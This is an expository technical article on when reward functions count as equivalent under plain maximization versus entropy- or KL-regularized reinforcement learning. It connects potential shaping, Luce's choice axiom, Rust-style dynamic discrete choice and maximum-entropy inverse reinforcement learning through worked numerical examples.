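# How entropy and KL regularization change which reward functions count as the same objective

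## Rewards, policies and what ordinary maximization ignores

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. A *reward function* gives a number to each step the agent can take, and a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the standard account, the agent looks for a policy with the highest expected total reward. Many systems instead maximize expected reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour (entropy), or expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from some earlier policy (KL divergence). Fine-tuning a language model on human judgements commonly involves a KL penalty. Both the bonus and the penalty are called regularization.

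Whether two reward functions express the same objective can depend on whether the agent is regularized. Doubling every reward doesn't change what a pure maximizer does, because the best policy for R is also the best policy for 2R. But it usually changes the behaviour of an agent with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty of fixed weight. Mathematicians have worked out exactly when two reward functions are equivalent for pure maximizers.

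### A robot at a fork

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule (the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s), a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state when the agent follows the policy.

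Suppose a delivery robot starts at a fork. It can take the street straight to the depot for a reward of 2, or go to a park for no reward and then to the depot for a reward of 3. At the depot, it stays put and earns nothing more. With γ = 0.9, the street route is worth 2 and the park route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the optimal policy always goes through the park. Doubling the rewards makes the routes worth 4 and 5.4, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

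Now add entropy. The entropy of a policy in a state, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices: it is zero if the robot always does the same thing and log 2, about 0.69, if it splits evenly between two actions. Let the robot maximize expected reward plus β times entropy, where the weight β is the *temperature*, and set β = 1. The best policy is now a mixture that takes the park 67% of the time. Moving more probability to the park would gain reward at a rate of 0.7, but beyond 67% the loss of entropy outweighs the gain. After doubling, the same move gains reward at a rate of 1.4 while the entropy it costs is what it was, and the balance shifts to 80%. (Doubling β as well would bring it back to 67%.)

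KL divergence works much the same way, but it measures distance from a particular *reference policy*. It equals Σ π(a|s) log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)), which is zero when the two policies agree. If the reference policy takes the park one time in ten and the penalty has weight 1, the best policy takes it 18% of the time with the original rewards and 31% with the doubled ones. If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, the divergence equals the logarithm of the number of actions minus the entropy, so an entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with that reference, up to a constant.

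A language model fits this scheme as a one-step decision problem. The prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. The episode ends after one action, so discounting has no effect. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible response. The reward is a score for the response, often computed by a second network called the *reward model*. A pure maximizer would always answer a prompt with the highest-scoring response.

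### Utility has no natural zero or unit

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied agents who rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. They showed that if the ranking satisfies certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Only *positive affine* changes to this function, which multiply it by a positive number and add a constant, preserve the ranking. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) starts from this classical result when it considers preferences over trajectories.

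For any outcome x between the worst and the best, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The agent's preferences determine p, so every utility function that represents them must place x the same fraction p of the way from the lowest utility to the highest. Only the utilities of the worst and best outcomes can be chosen freely, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit assign different numbers to the freezing and boiling points of water.

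In a decision problem, a trajectory can serve as the outcome and its return as the utility. But a designer specifies rewards for individual steps, and a change to those rewards that doesn't look affine can still produce an affine change in the return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all lotteries over trajectories from a given starting state the same way exactly when they differ by positive scaling and *potential shaping*.

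### Potential shaping

Rewards in a hard task may lie many steps away, so engineers add intermediate rewards to guide the learner. These can backfire badly. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a learning agent on a bicycle earned reward for driving towards a goal and was not penalized for driving away from it. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

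Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed which added rewards are safe. Choose any function Φ of states, the potential, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Every optimal policy for R is then optimal for R′, and the other way round. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with their discounts. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel. After N steps the sum has collapsed to

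γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γᴺ shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action affects the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Under such a scheme, the bicycle could not have gained reward by circling, because moving away from the goal would have cancelled the reward for approaching it.

In the robot example, let the potential be 2 at the park and 0 everywhere else. The step into the park now gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, the step from the park to the depot gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the route is still worth 1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.7. Shaping changes when reward arrives without changing the total. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that it also preserves the gaps between the values of different actions in a state, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. According to the notes, Porteus had a similar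 result in 1975.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy without further assumptions about the decision problem. A designer who does not know the transition rule therefore cannot be certain that any other addition is safe. Knowing the rule allows the designer to identify other safe additions.

### Three meanings of "the same reward"

A single prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 3, 2 and 0. Another reward function might agree with this one on the ranking of the responses, on the *policy ordering* (the ranking of all policies by expected total reward, including policies that choose at random), or only on the optimal policy.

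| Rewards for A, B, C | Same ranking of responses | Same policy ordering | Same optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3, 1, 0 | yes | no | yes |
| 3, 0, 2 | no | no | yes |

The middle row fails to preserve the ordering of policies because policies can randomize. Under the original rewards, a policy that always gives B earns 2, while one that tosses a coin between A and C earns 1.5. When B is worth 1, always giving B earns only 1, so the coin-toss policy ranks higher.

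All three rows keep the optimal policy, but rewards that rank outcomes identically are guaranteed to share an optimal policy only when the agent picks its outcome directly. Suppose a safe button yields B and a risky one yields A or C with equal chance. If A, B and C have rewards 3, 2 and 0, the agent presses the safe button, because the risky one averages 1.5. If B's reward is 1 instead, the agent presses the risky button, though the ranking is unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues find that most kinds of data suffice to compute an optimal policy, but they except error-free comparisons of trajectories for this reason. Such comparisons show only how the trajectories rank, which is not enough when outcomes depend on chance.

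By Theorem 26 of Skalse and Abate, two reward functions in a given decision problem with finitely many states and actions order all policies the same way if and only if potential shaping, positive scaling and *next-state redistribution* can turn the first into the second. Redistribution changes how the reward depends on the next state but keeps its expected value for each state and action. Suppose the robot's street ends at a dry depot or a wet one with equal probability. A reward of 2 in either case, a reward of 4 if dry and 0 if wet, and a reward of 0 if dry and 4 if wet all average 2, so every policy has the same expected return under all three. Redistribution can also change the reward of impossible transitions arbitrarily.

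The proof starts by counting how often each policy makes each transition, with later occurrences discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum of these counts times the corresponding rewards, so it is linear in the counts. Two such linear functions can order the policies alike only if one is a positive affine function of the other. Skalse and Abate then count dimensions to find which changes of reward leave every policy's return unchanged. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Redistribution accounts for 360 of these dimensions and shaping for 10. The remaining 30 match the number of free probabilities in a policy, three for each state. Most of the dimensions of a reward function therefore have no effect under plain maximization, even when two reward functions must agree on the order of all policies and not just on the optimum.

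Asking only for the same optimal policies enlarges the class further. By Skalse and Abate's Theorem 27, R₂ has the same optimal policies as R₁ exactly when some function ψ of states satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are optimal under R₁ and for no others. Here E is the average over next states. In other words, one may invent any new value function ψ, give the optimal actions rewards that attain it, and let every other action fall short by as much or as little as one likes. If the robot's street paid 2.6, or −1000, the park would still be optimal. The entropy-regularized robot with β = 1 would take the park 52% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second.

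For a language model, these classes are simple. With the reward and the potential of the finished state fixed at zero, shaping adds −Φ(prompt) to the score of every response. This is a *per-prompt shift*, a number that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Redistribution changes nothing, since only one next state is possible. So two reward functions order all policies the same way exactly when the second equals c times the first plus a per-prompt shift, with the same positive c for all prompts. They share their optimal policies whenever the same response or responses score highest on each prompt.

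Equivalence in either sense holds for particular transitions and a particular discount factor, and it can fail when either changes. If γ is lowered to 0.5 in the shaping example above, the original rewards make the park worth 1.5, so the robot should take the street for 2. The shaped rewards, 1.8 for entering the park and 1 for leaving it, make the park worth 1.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3, so the robot should go through the park. Rewards related by redistribution can also stop being equivalent when the weather changes. If the depot is always dry, the robot should take the street when the reward of 4 is for dry, and the park when it is for wet. Skalse and Abate give a more extreme example on a grid, where two reward functions are equivalent while the floor is slippery but reward opposite directions once it is not.

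### A constant at every step

In an endless discounted task, adding the same number c to every reward does not change how policies rank. Each trajectory gains c + γc + γ²c and so on, which comes to c/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. Skalse and Abate note that this is a case of potential shaping, because if every state has the potential Φ = c/(γ − 1), then γΦ − Φ equals c. Charging the robot 1 for each step, including the steps it spends standing at the depot, lowers the return of both routes by 10, so the park route stays ahead.

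If the episode instead ends on arrival, the charge stops there. The street takes one step and is now worth 2 − 1 = 1. The way through the park takes two steps and is worth 2.7 − 1 − 0.9 = 0.8, so the robot switches to the street.

The problem comes from the term γᴺΦ(s_N), which remains in the telescoping sum for an episode of N steps, as Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. This term depends on when the episode ends and in which state, and the agent's actions can influence both. In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, the other with no reward and a potential of 1000. Shaping makes the agent prefer the state with no reward for any γ above 10/99. The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues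 include this requirement for terminal states in their definition of shaping, which rules out any nonzero constant potential.

If a language model's action is a whole response, every episode lasts one step, and adding a constant to all scores doesn't change what a pure maximizer does. If each token (a word or fragment of a word) is a separate action, the model decides when the episode ends, so adding a positive constant per token favours long responses and adding a negative one favours short responses.

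## Noisy choice and the unit of utility, from Luce to dynamic discrete choice

People who face the same choice twice don't always choose the same way. Psychologists used this inconsistency to measure preferences long before reinforcement learning existed. If someone picks coffee over tea 95 times in 100, but tea over milk only 55 times in 100, the gap between coffee and tea seems wider than the gap between tea and milk, which a ranking of the three drinks could not show.

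### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition on choice probabilities, now known as the choice axiom. Suppose a menu A contains a smaller menu B, and a is an option in B. Under the axiom, the probability of choosing a from A equals the probability of choosing any option in B from A, times the probability of choosing a from B alone. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, give an equivalent condition, that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. If coffee is twice as likely as tea when they are the only options, it must stay twice as likely when milk is added.

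Luce proved that choice probabilities above zero satisfy the axiom exactly when each option i has a positive number vᵢ such that

P(i) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum runs over the menu. The data fix these numbers up to a common multiplier. Writing vᵢ as exp(uᵢ) gives what economists call the multinomial logit, P(i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ), and the free multiplier becomes a constant that one can add to every u.

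For a menu of two, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Developers now commonly use it to train reward models. The model implies that odds multiply. If the odds of choosing coffee over tea are 2 to 1 and the odds of choosing tea over milk are 3 to 1, then the odds of choosing coffee over milk must be 6 to 1. An experimenter can test this prediction.

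### Utility plus random error

L. L. Thurstone had given a different account in 1927. In his account, each option has a fixed value plus a random disturbance, drawn afresh for each choice, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Thurstone assumed the disturbances were normally distributed. Luce noticed that, for choices between two options, this gives almost the same predictions as the choice axiom.

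The disturbances must follow the Gumbel, or double exponential, distribution to give Luce's formula exactly. Under this distribution, the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley with showing that it works. Yellott proved that no other distribution of independent disturbances gives the formula once menus can hold three options, although some others do for pairs. The economist Daniel McFadden derived the logit from the maximization of utility plus random error and made it a practical tool for studying choices such as how people travel to work.

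The derivation is short. Let option i have total utility uᵢ + βεᵢ, where β is the scale of the noise. (The letter is the same as for temperature because the two turn out to play the same part.) Option i wins if uᵢ/β + εᵢ is the largest such sum. If ε is Gumbel, then e^(−ε) has an exponential distribution, the distribution of waiting times for an event that occurs at a constant rate. The largest sum therefore belongs to the option with the shortest waiting time, where option i's event has the rate exp(uᵢ/β). Among several independent events of this kind, each comes first with a probability equal to its share of the total rate, so

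P(i) = exp(uᵢ/β) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/β).

### Caring twice as much or being half as noisy

Option i beats option j when uᵢ + βεᵢ > uⱼ + βεⱼ, which rearranges to

εⱼ − εᵢ < (uᵢ − uⱼ)/β.

Utility and noise scale enter only through the ratio on the right. Adding a constant to all utilities does not change this ratio, and neither does multiplying the utilities and β by the same positive number. None of this depends on the Gumbel distribution.

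Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo choose among coffee, tea and milk:

| | Utilities of coffee, tea, milk | Noise scale β | Shares of coffee, tea, milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| Ben | 2, 0, −2 | 1 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |
| Cleo | 1, 0, −1 | 0.5 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% |

Ben cares twice as much as Ann about the drinks. Cleo cares as much as Ann but is half as noisy. Ben and Cleo will have the same choice frequencies on every menu of these drinks, so we can't tell them apart with any amount of choice data.

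Economists deal with this by adopting a convention for the noise scale. SAS's *The BCHOICE Procedure*, the manual for a statistical program, notes that the usual logit convention sets the error variance to π²/6, about 1.6, instead of 1, which makes the estimated coefficients larger by a factor of √1.6, about 1.3. The same person can therefore have a reported utility of 1.3 under the logit convention and 1 under the other.

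### Utility gaps as log-odds

Taking logarithms of the logit formula gives

log(P(i)/P(j)) = (uᵢ − uⱼ)/β.

With β set to 1, a utility gap of 1 means odds of e to 1, or a 73% chance of choosing the better of two options. This gives utility a unit, though it still has no natural zero. When the noise scale is fixed, utilities of 3, 2 and 0 for three drinks imply different choice probabilities from 3, 1 and 0, because the middle drink's utility affects how often people choose it.

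Information about the size of utility gaps disappears as the noise shrinks. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that in the limit only the options with the highest utility have positive probability, and differences in the options' average errors matter only for breaking ties. The better of two options is then chosen 100% of the time, whether the utility gap is 0.1 or 10.

How well log-odds measure strength of preference depends on where the randomness comes from. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that a single person whose utilities fluctuate is formally equivalent to a population whose members have fixed but different utilities. If 73% of a group choose coffee over tea, the log-odds are about 1 whether everyone mildly prefers coffee or 73% can't stand tea and the rest can't stand coffee.

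Utilities inferred from noisy choices also need not agree with the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred from lotteries, because Luce's axiom doesn't constrain how a person values a coin toss between two outcomes. Tea lies halfway between coffee and milk on the logit scale if the person chooses coffee over tea as often as tea over milk, but on the lottery scale it lies halfway if the person is indifferent between tea and a coin toss between coffee and milk.

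### The red bus and the blue bus

Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes the bus half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue. If an analyst enters car, red bus and blue bus as three options with equal utility, the logit gives each a third, so the car's predicted share drops from a half even though nothing the commuter values has changed.

Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, and the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) attributes the version with buses to McFadden. The course notes trace the failure to the assumption that the errors are independent. Each bus gets its own random draw, so bus travel has two chances of looking better than the car.

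If an option has k identical copies, their combined weight is k·exp(u/β), which equals exp((u + β log k)/β). Having k copies therefore has the same effect as adding β log k to the utility of a single copy. For a noiseless chooser, β is zero and copies make no difference.

If every option has k copies, they all gain the same amount and the shares don't change. Yellott thought it reasonable to require this of any theory of choice. If someone is offered k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk, the probability that they choose coffee shouldn't depend on k. He proved that among models with independent and identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel distribution guarantees this. The same distribution produces Debreu's problem when some options have more copies than others.

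Changing the error distribution would not solve the problem. In McFadden's example, people are indifferent on average between a pony and a bicycle, and regard two bicycles of different colours as equivalent. We would expect them to choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. But all three options are equally popular in pairwise choices, so a formula based only on average utilities cannot give the pony a higher probability than either bicycle. The analyst has to supply information about which options are similar.

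One way is to let similar options share part of their error. McFadden favoured a model with normally distributed tastes and errors, but in 1976 its probabilities were impractical to compute for more than four options. The nested logit is simpler, and *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) presents it as a remedy for some of the logit's limitations. The analyst puts the two buses in a nest with a dissimilarity parameter ρ between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the nest has weight (Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/ρ))^ρ. If the car and both buses have utility 0, the car has weight 1 and the nest has weight 2^ρ. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary logit, and the probability of choosing the car is one third. It rises to 41% at ρ = 0.5 and approaches one half as ρ approaches zero, the same as if there were only one bus.

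Correlation between the options' noise terms changes what can be learned from choices only if it is uneven across options. The textbook chapter *Multiple Choice* shows that if one dissimilarity parameter covers all the options, the result is an ordinary logit with every coefficient divided by that parameter. That parameter then cannot be identified from choice data, for the same reason that the noise scale cannot.

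### Rust's engines and the value of later choices

Many decisions affect later options more than a commuter's choice does. In 1987 the economist John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Replacing an engine is expensive now, but keeping an old one is likely to raise later costs. Rust modelled this as a Markov decision process in which each action carries a random shock that Zurcher sees but the economist doesn't. Economists call such models *dynamic discrete choice*.

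The agent knows that there will be new shocks in every period and that it will be able to respond to them. Write R(s, a) for the expected reward of action a in state s, and let the shocks be Gumbel with mean zero and scale β. The value of an action, before adding its current shock, is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)], with V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β),

and the agent chooses a with probability exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/β). The logarithm of a sum appears because the highest of several Gumbel variables is again Gumbel, and V is its average. Doubling R and β together doubles Q and V and leaves the probabilities alone, so the scale problem carries over. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) sets the scale to 1 for this reason and describes that as standard in both fields.

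Machine-learning researchers derived the same formulas from the entropy bonus and call the recursion the soft Bellman equation. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) sets out the equivalence formally. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that when the shock scale and entropy weight both equal 1, the same reward and discount factor give the same action values and policy in both models.

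According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the entropy term equals the expected shock on the option the agent chooses when it chooses optimally. For example, the delivery robot's street route is worth 2 and its park route 2.7, and with β = 1 it takes the park 67% of the time. It would take the park just as often if its objective had no entropy term but it received a mean-zero Gumbel shock on each route and took the route with the higher total. The shock on the chosen route averages more than zero because the robot tends to choose routes with high shocks. When it takes the park, that shock averages −log 0.67, or 0.40. When it takes the street, the shock has to be larger to make up for the lower reward, and averages −log 0.33, or 1.10. Over both routes, the chosen shock averages 0.64, which is the entropy of the robot's policy.

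The two robots have different objectives. The robot with shocks always takes the best action given everything it knows, and it looks random only to an observer who can't see the shocks. The robot with an entropy bonus randomizes because its objective rewards randomness. Kang notes that data on states and actions cannot distinguish these two accounts.

V includes the benefit of later shocks, so the duplicate-option problem also affects earlier choices. Suppose the park has two identical gates to the depot instead of one, each with its own shock. Being in the park is then worth log 2 more, which adds 0.62 to the value of the park route after discounting. The robot now takes the park 79% of the time instead of 67%.

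### What choices reveal about payoffs

Economists usually want to go the other way, from observed choices to payoffs. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that even an analyst who knows the transition rule, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks can recover payoffs from choices only after fixing the payoff of one action in every state. Kang uses engine replacement as this anchor action in Rust's problem.

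Kang's version of the proof also gives a recipe. Let a₀ be the anchor, with payoff zero. The log-odds of any action against a₀ give the difference between their Q-values. The probability of a₀ itself gives V, through the equation

V(s) = −β log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀],

which contains no unknown payoffs and has a single solution. The Q-values follow, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] from each leaves the payoff.

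If the robot's anchors are the street at the fork and the only available action in the park and at the depot, the recipe gives a reward of 0.7 for entering the park and zero for everything else. The true rewards were 2 for the street, 0 for entering the park and 3 for leaving it. The recovered rewards are a potential shaping of the true ones, with a potential of 2 at the fork, 3 in the park and 0 at the depot. Later theorems describe all the rewards that produce the same choices.

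Kang calls the anchor a normalization rather than a restriction because it doesn't limit which behaviour the model can represent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that any reward that fits the behaviour gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. If either changes, a wrong anchor leads to wrong predictions. With γ lowered to 0.5, the robot takes the park 38% of the time under its true rewards, but an analyst using the recovered rewards would still predict 67%.

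Choices also don't reveal the discount factor without further restrictions, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) recall from Rust's work and from Magnac and Thesmar's. The recovered payoffs for the robot reproduce its behaviour at any γ, because all the reward they contain arrives at the first step. *Identifying the discount factor* (2020) concludes from this that choice data cannot falsify these models unless the analyst adds exclusion restrictions, which could come from knowing that some variable affects the future but not current payoffs. This is because, if a policy π gives every action positive probability and the reward for each action is β log π(a|s), then V is zero in every state and π is optimal whatever the discount factor. For the robot, this reward is −0.40 for the park and −1.10 for the street.

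## Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes the reward's scale matter

Economists can fix the scale of the noise by convention because people's choices don't reveal it, but an engineer who builds an agent has to choose it. Between about 2007 and 2018, researchers in control theory and machine learning added an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, weighted by β, to the agent's objective. If a walking robot's reward is the distance it covers, measuring in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every reward by 100, which changes the best way for the robot to walk unless β is multiplied by 100 too.

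### The best policy for a single choice

Suppose an agent faces one choice, in which action a has payoff q(a). It picks the probabilities p(a) that maximize expected payoff plus β times entropy:

Σ p(a) q(a) − β Σ p(a) log p(a).

Let Z = Σ exp(q(a)/β) and p*(a) = exp(q(a)/β)/Z. Taking logarithms gives q(a) = β log p*(a) + β log Z, and substituting this for q(a) turns the objective into

β log Z − β Σ p(a) log(p(a)/p*(a)).

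The first term doesn't depend on p. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of p from p*, which is zero when p equals p* and positive otherwise. So p* is the only optimum, and the objective's value there is β log Z. With n actions, this exceeds the highest payoff by at most β log n.

A KL penalty relative to a reference policy π_ref is equivalent to an entropy bonus with β log π_ref(a) added to each payoff, so the same calculation applies. The best p(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) exp(q(a)/β), a formula that comes up again with language models.

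### The soft Bellman equation

In a longer problem, start from the last step. The payoffs there are just the rewards, so the state is worth β log Σ exp(R/β). One step earlier, the payoff of an action is its reward plus the discounted worth of the state it leads to, and that worth already includes the entropy the agent will collect later. The agent therefore faces another single choice, with payoffs

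Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

and the solution is

V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β) and π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

The equations for Q and V together form the *soft Bellman equation*, which Rust's model also satisfies, and π is the *soft-optimal policy*. As β approaches zero, the logarithm of the sum becomes a maximum over actions, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation.

If the problem has no last step, V can be found by starting from a guess and applying the equations repeatedly. An error of at most d in V causes an error of at most γd in both Q and the next V, so the error shrinks toward zero when γ is below 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) proves that this procedure converges and uses it as the basis for the soft Q-learning algorithm.

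### Scaling and shaping

Maximizing c times the expected return plus β times the entropy is the same as maximizing the expected return plus β/c times the entropy, since the two objectives differ only by the factor c. Multiplying all rewards by c is therefore equivalent to dividing β by c. In the soft Bellman equation, too, multiplying R and β by the same number doesn't change the choice probabilities, as in Rust's model. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) omits the temperature from its formulas because dividing the rewards by it has the same effect.

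As the reward multiplier c grows, the agent comes closer to maximizing reward alone, and as c shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to maximizing entropy alone. Even an agent that maximizes only entropy may favor some actions in a state, because some lead to more choices later than others.

Potential shaping is harmless at any temperature. Replace R by R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and try V − Φ as the new value function. The new payoff of an action is

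E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action's payoff in the state falls by the same Φ(s), so β log Z also falls by Φ(s), and the new value is V(s) − Φ(s). The difference Q − V and the policy are therefore unchanged. (As with ordinary maximization, the potential must be zero where an episode ends.) Scaling the reward, by contrast, multiplies Q − V.

Reward scale therefore matters when inferring rewards from behaviour with maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. This method models a demonstrator who earns an entropy bonus as well as the reward, and at a fixed β the reward's scale affects what that demonstrator does. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the method but says that scale and potential shaping never change the optimal policy and so may be ignored, which is true for a demonstrator who maximizes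 reward alone.

### Shortest paths with a price on control

Todorov (2007), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, studied a system that moves at random if left alone. A controller can change its transition probabilities, at a cost equal to the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the default ones. Each state s also has a cost q(s). In this setting β is fixed at 1, and the lowest achievable cost v satisfies

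exp(−v(s)) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)),

where p is the default. This is the soft Bellman equation for a KL penalty, written for costs. It is linear in exp(−v), so standard linear algebra can solve it.

Todorov used it to find shortest paths in a network. The default was a random walk, and each step before the destination added a fixed penalty k. When k is large, the penalty for departing from the random walk becomes negligible by comparison, and v/k approaches the length of the shortest path. With k = 50, rounding v/k down gave the correct lengths. With k = 1, the estimates were too large, although they were almost perfectly correlated with those for k = 50 (R² = 0.997).

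A smaller case shows where the excess comes from. Suppose a walker is one step from its destination, with a dead end on the other side, and by default goes either way with equal probability. If a step costs 1, the best controller sends the walker the right way 93% of the time, and v/k is 1.62 instead of 1. If a step costs 50, the controller almost always sends it the right way, and v/k is 1.01.

The size of the step cost would make no difference to the solution of an ordinary shortest-path problem. Todorov relies on this elsewhere in the paper, when he approximates ordinary decision problems by linearly solvable ones. If the construction produces a negative state cost, he suggests multiplying all the costs of the original problem by a positive constant, which doesn't affect its optimal control. The approximating problem can't be rescaled this way, because its control cost is in fixed units.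 *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* presents a later model in the same framework, with an explicit constant that gives the strength of the control cost in units of reward.

### Taxi routes and two kinds of noisy agent

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer drivers' preferences from their routes, using location data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers that covered more than 100,000 miles. Many probability distributions over routes match the same average features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which makes the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

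For deterministic problems without discounting, this is the soft-optimal policy with β = 1. The log probability of each choice is then R + V(s′) − V(s). When these are summed along a route, the values cancel in pairs, as the potentials did in shaping, so the route's log probability is its total reward minus V at the start. Routes with equal total reward are therefore equally probable, however the choices branch along the way.

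Ziebart and colleagues compared this with an earlier model in which a *Boltzmann-rational* driver picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)), where Q* is the ordinary optimal value. Q* is the expected return if every later choice is optimal, but this driver will be just as noisy at the next junction. The soft Q-value accounts for this later randomness and includes its entropy as a benefit.

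In their example, three equally good routes lead from A to B. One splits off at the start, and the other two separate later. The soft-optimal driver takes each route a third of the time. The Boltzmann-rational driver takes the first route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, because it chooses evenly between the two branches at each junction. On the return trip, the Boltzmann-rational driver's proportions change because the routes branch in a different order.

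On withheld trips, the most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model. The average log probability of a route was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the Boltzmann-rational model. The gap is clearer in the second measure, which tests the probabilities and not just the most likely route.

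The model has no separate temperature, so the fitted weights also reflect how noisy the drivers' choices were. Ziebart and colleagues converted the costs to seconds for presentation by fixing motorway driving at 65 miles per hour. In these units, each extra road segment added 1.4 seconds to a route's cost. The conversion keeps the trade-offs between kinds of road, but using the converted costs in the formula without also changing β would give different route probabilities.

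Their treatment of chance was approximate. It weights each path by the exponential of its reward and by the probability of its random outcomes, which makes gambles too attractive. Under this formula, an agent choosing between a certain reward of 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0 gambles 79% of the time, as if it could partly control the outcome. The formula is reasonable only if, as they assume, randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

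*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey) develops a version for information that arrives over time, and *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, 2010) extends it to control problems and games. Causal entropy counts only the randomness of the agent's own choices, given what it has seen so far. This leads to the soft Bellman equation above, which averages V over next states before taking exponentials, so the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the sure 2.

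### An example where rescaling flips the favoured action

An agent can go left or right. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 1.2. Going right gives no reward and leads to a second choice between two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. There is no discounting, and β = 1.

A maximizer goes left, since 1.2 is more than 1. A Boltzmann-rational agent compares the same two numbers and goes left with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%. For a soft-optimal agent, the second choice is worth log(e + e) = 1 + log 2, or 1.69, because having two equally good actions adds log 2, as duplicated options did for commuters. Going right is therefore worth more than going left, and the agent goes left 38% of the time.

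Multiplying all rewards by ten makes left worth 12 and right worth 10 + log 2, or 10.69, because the entropy of the second choice doesn't grow with the rewards. The soft-optimal agent then goes left 79% of the time.

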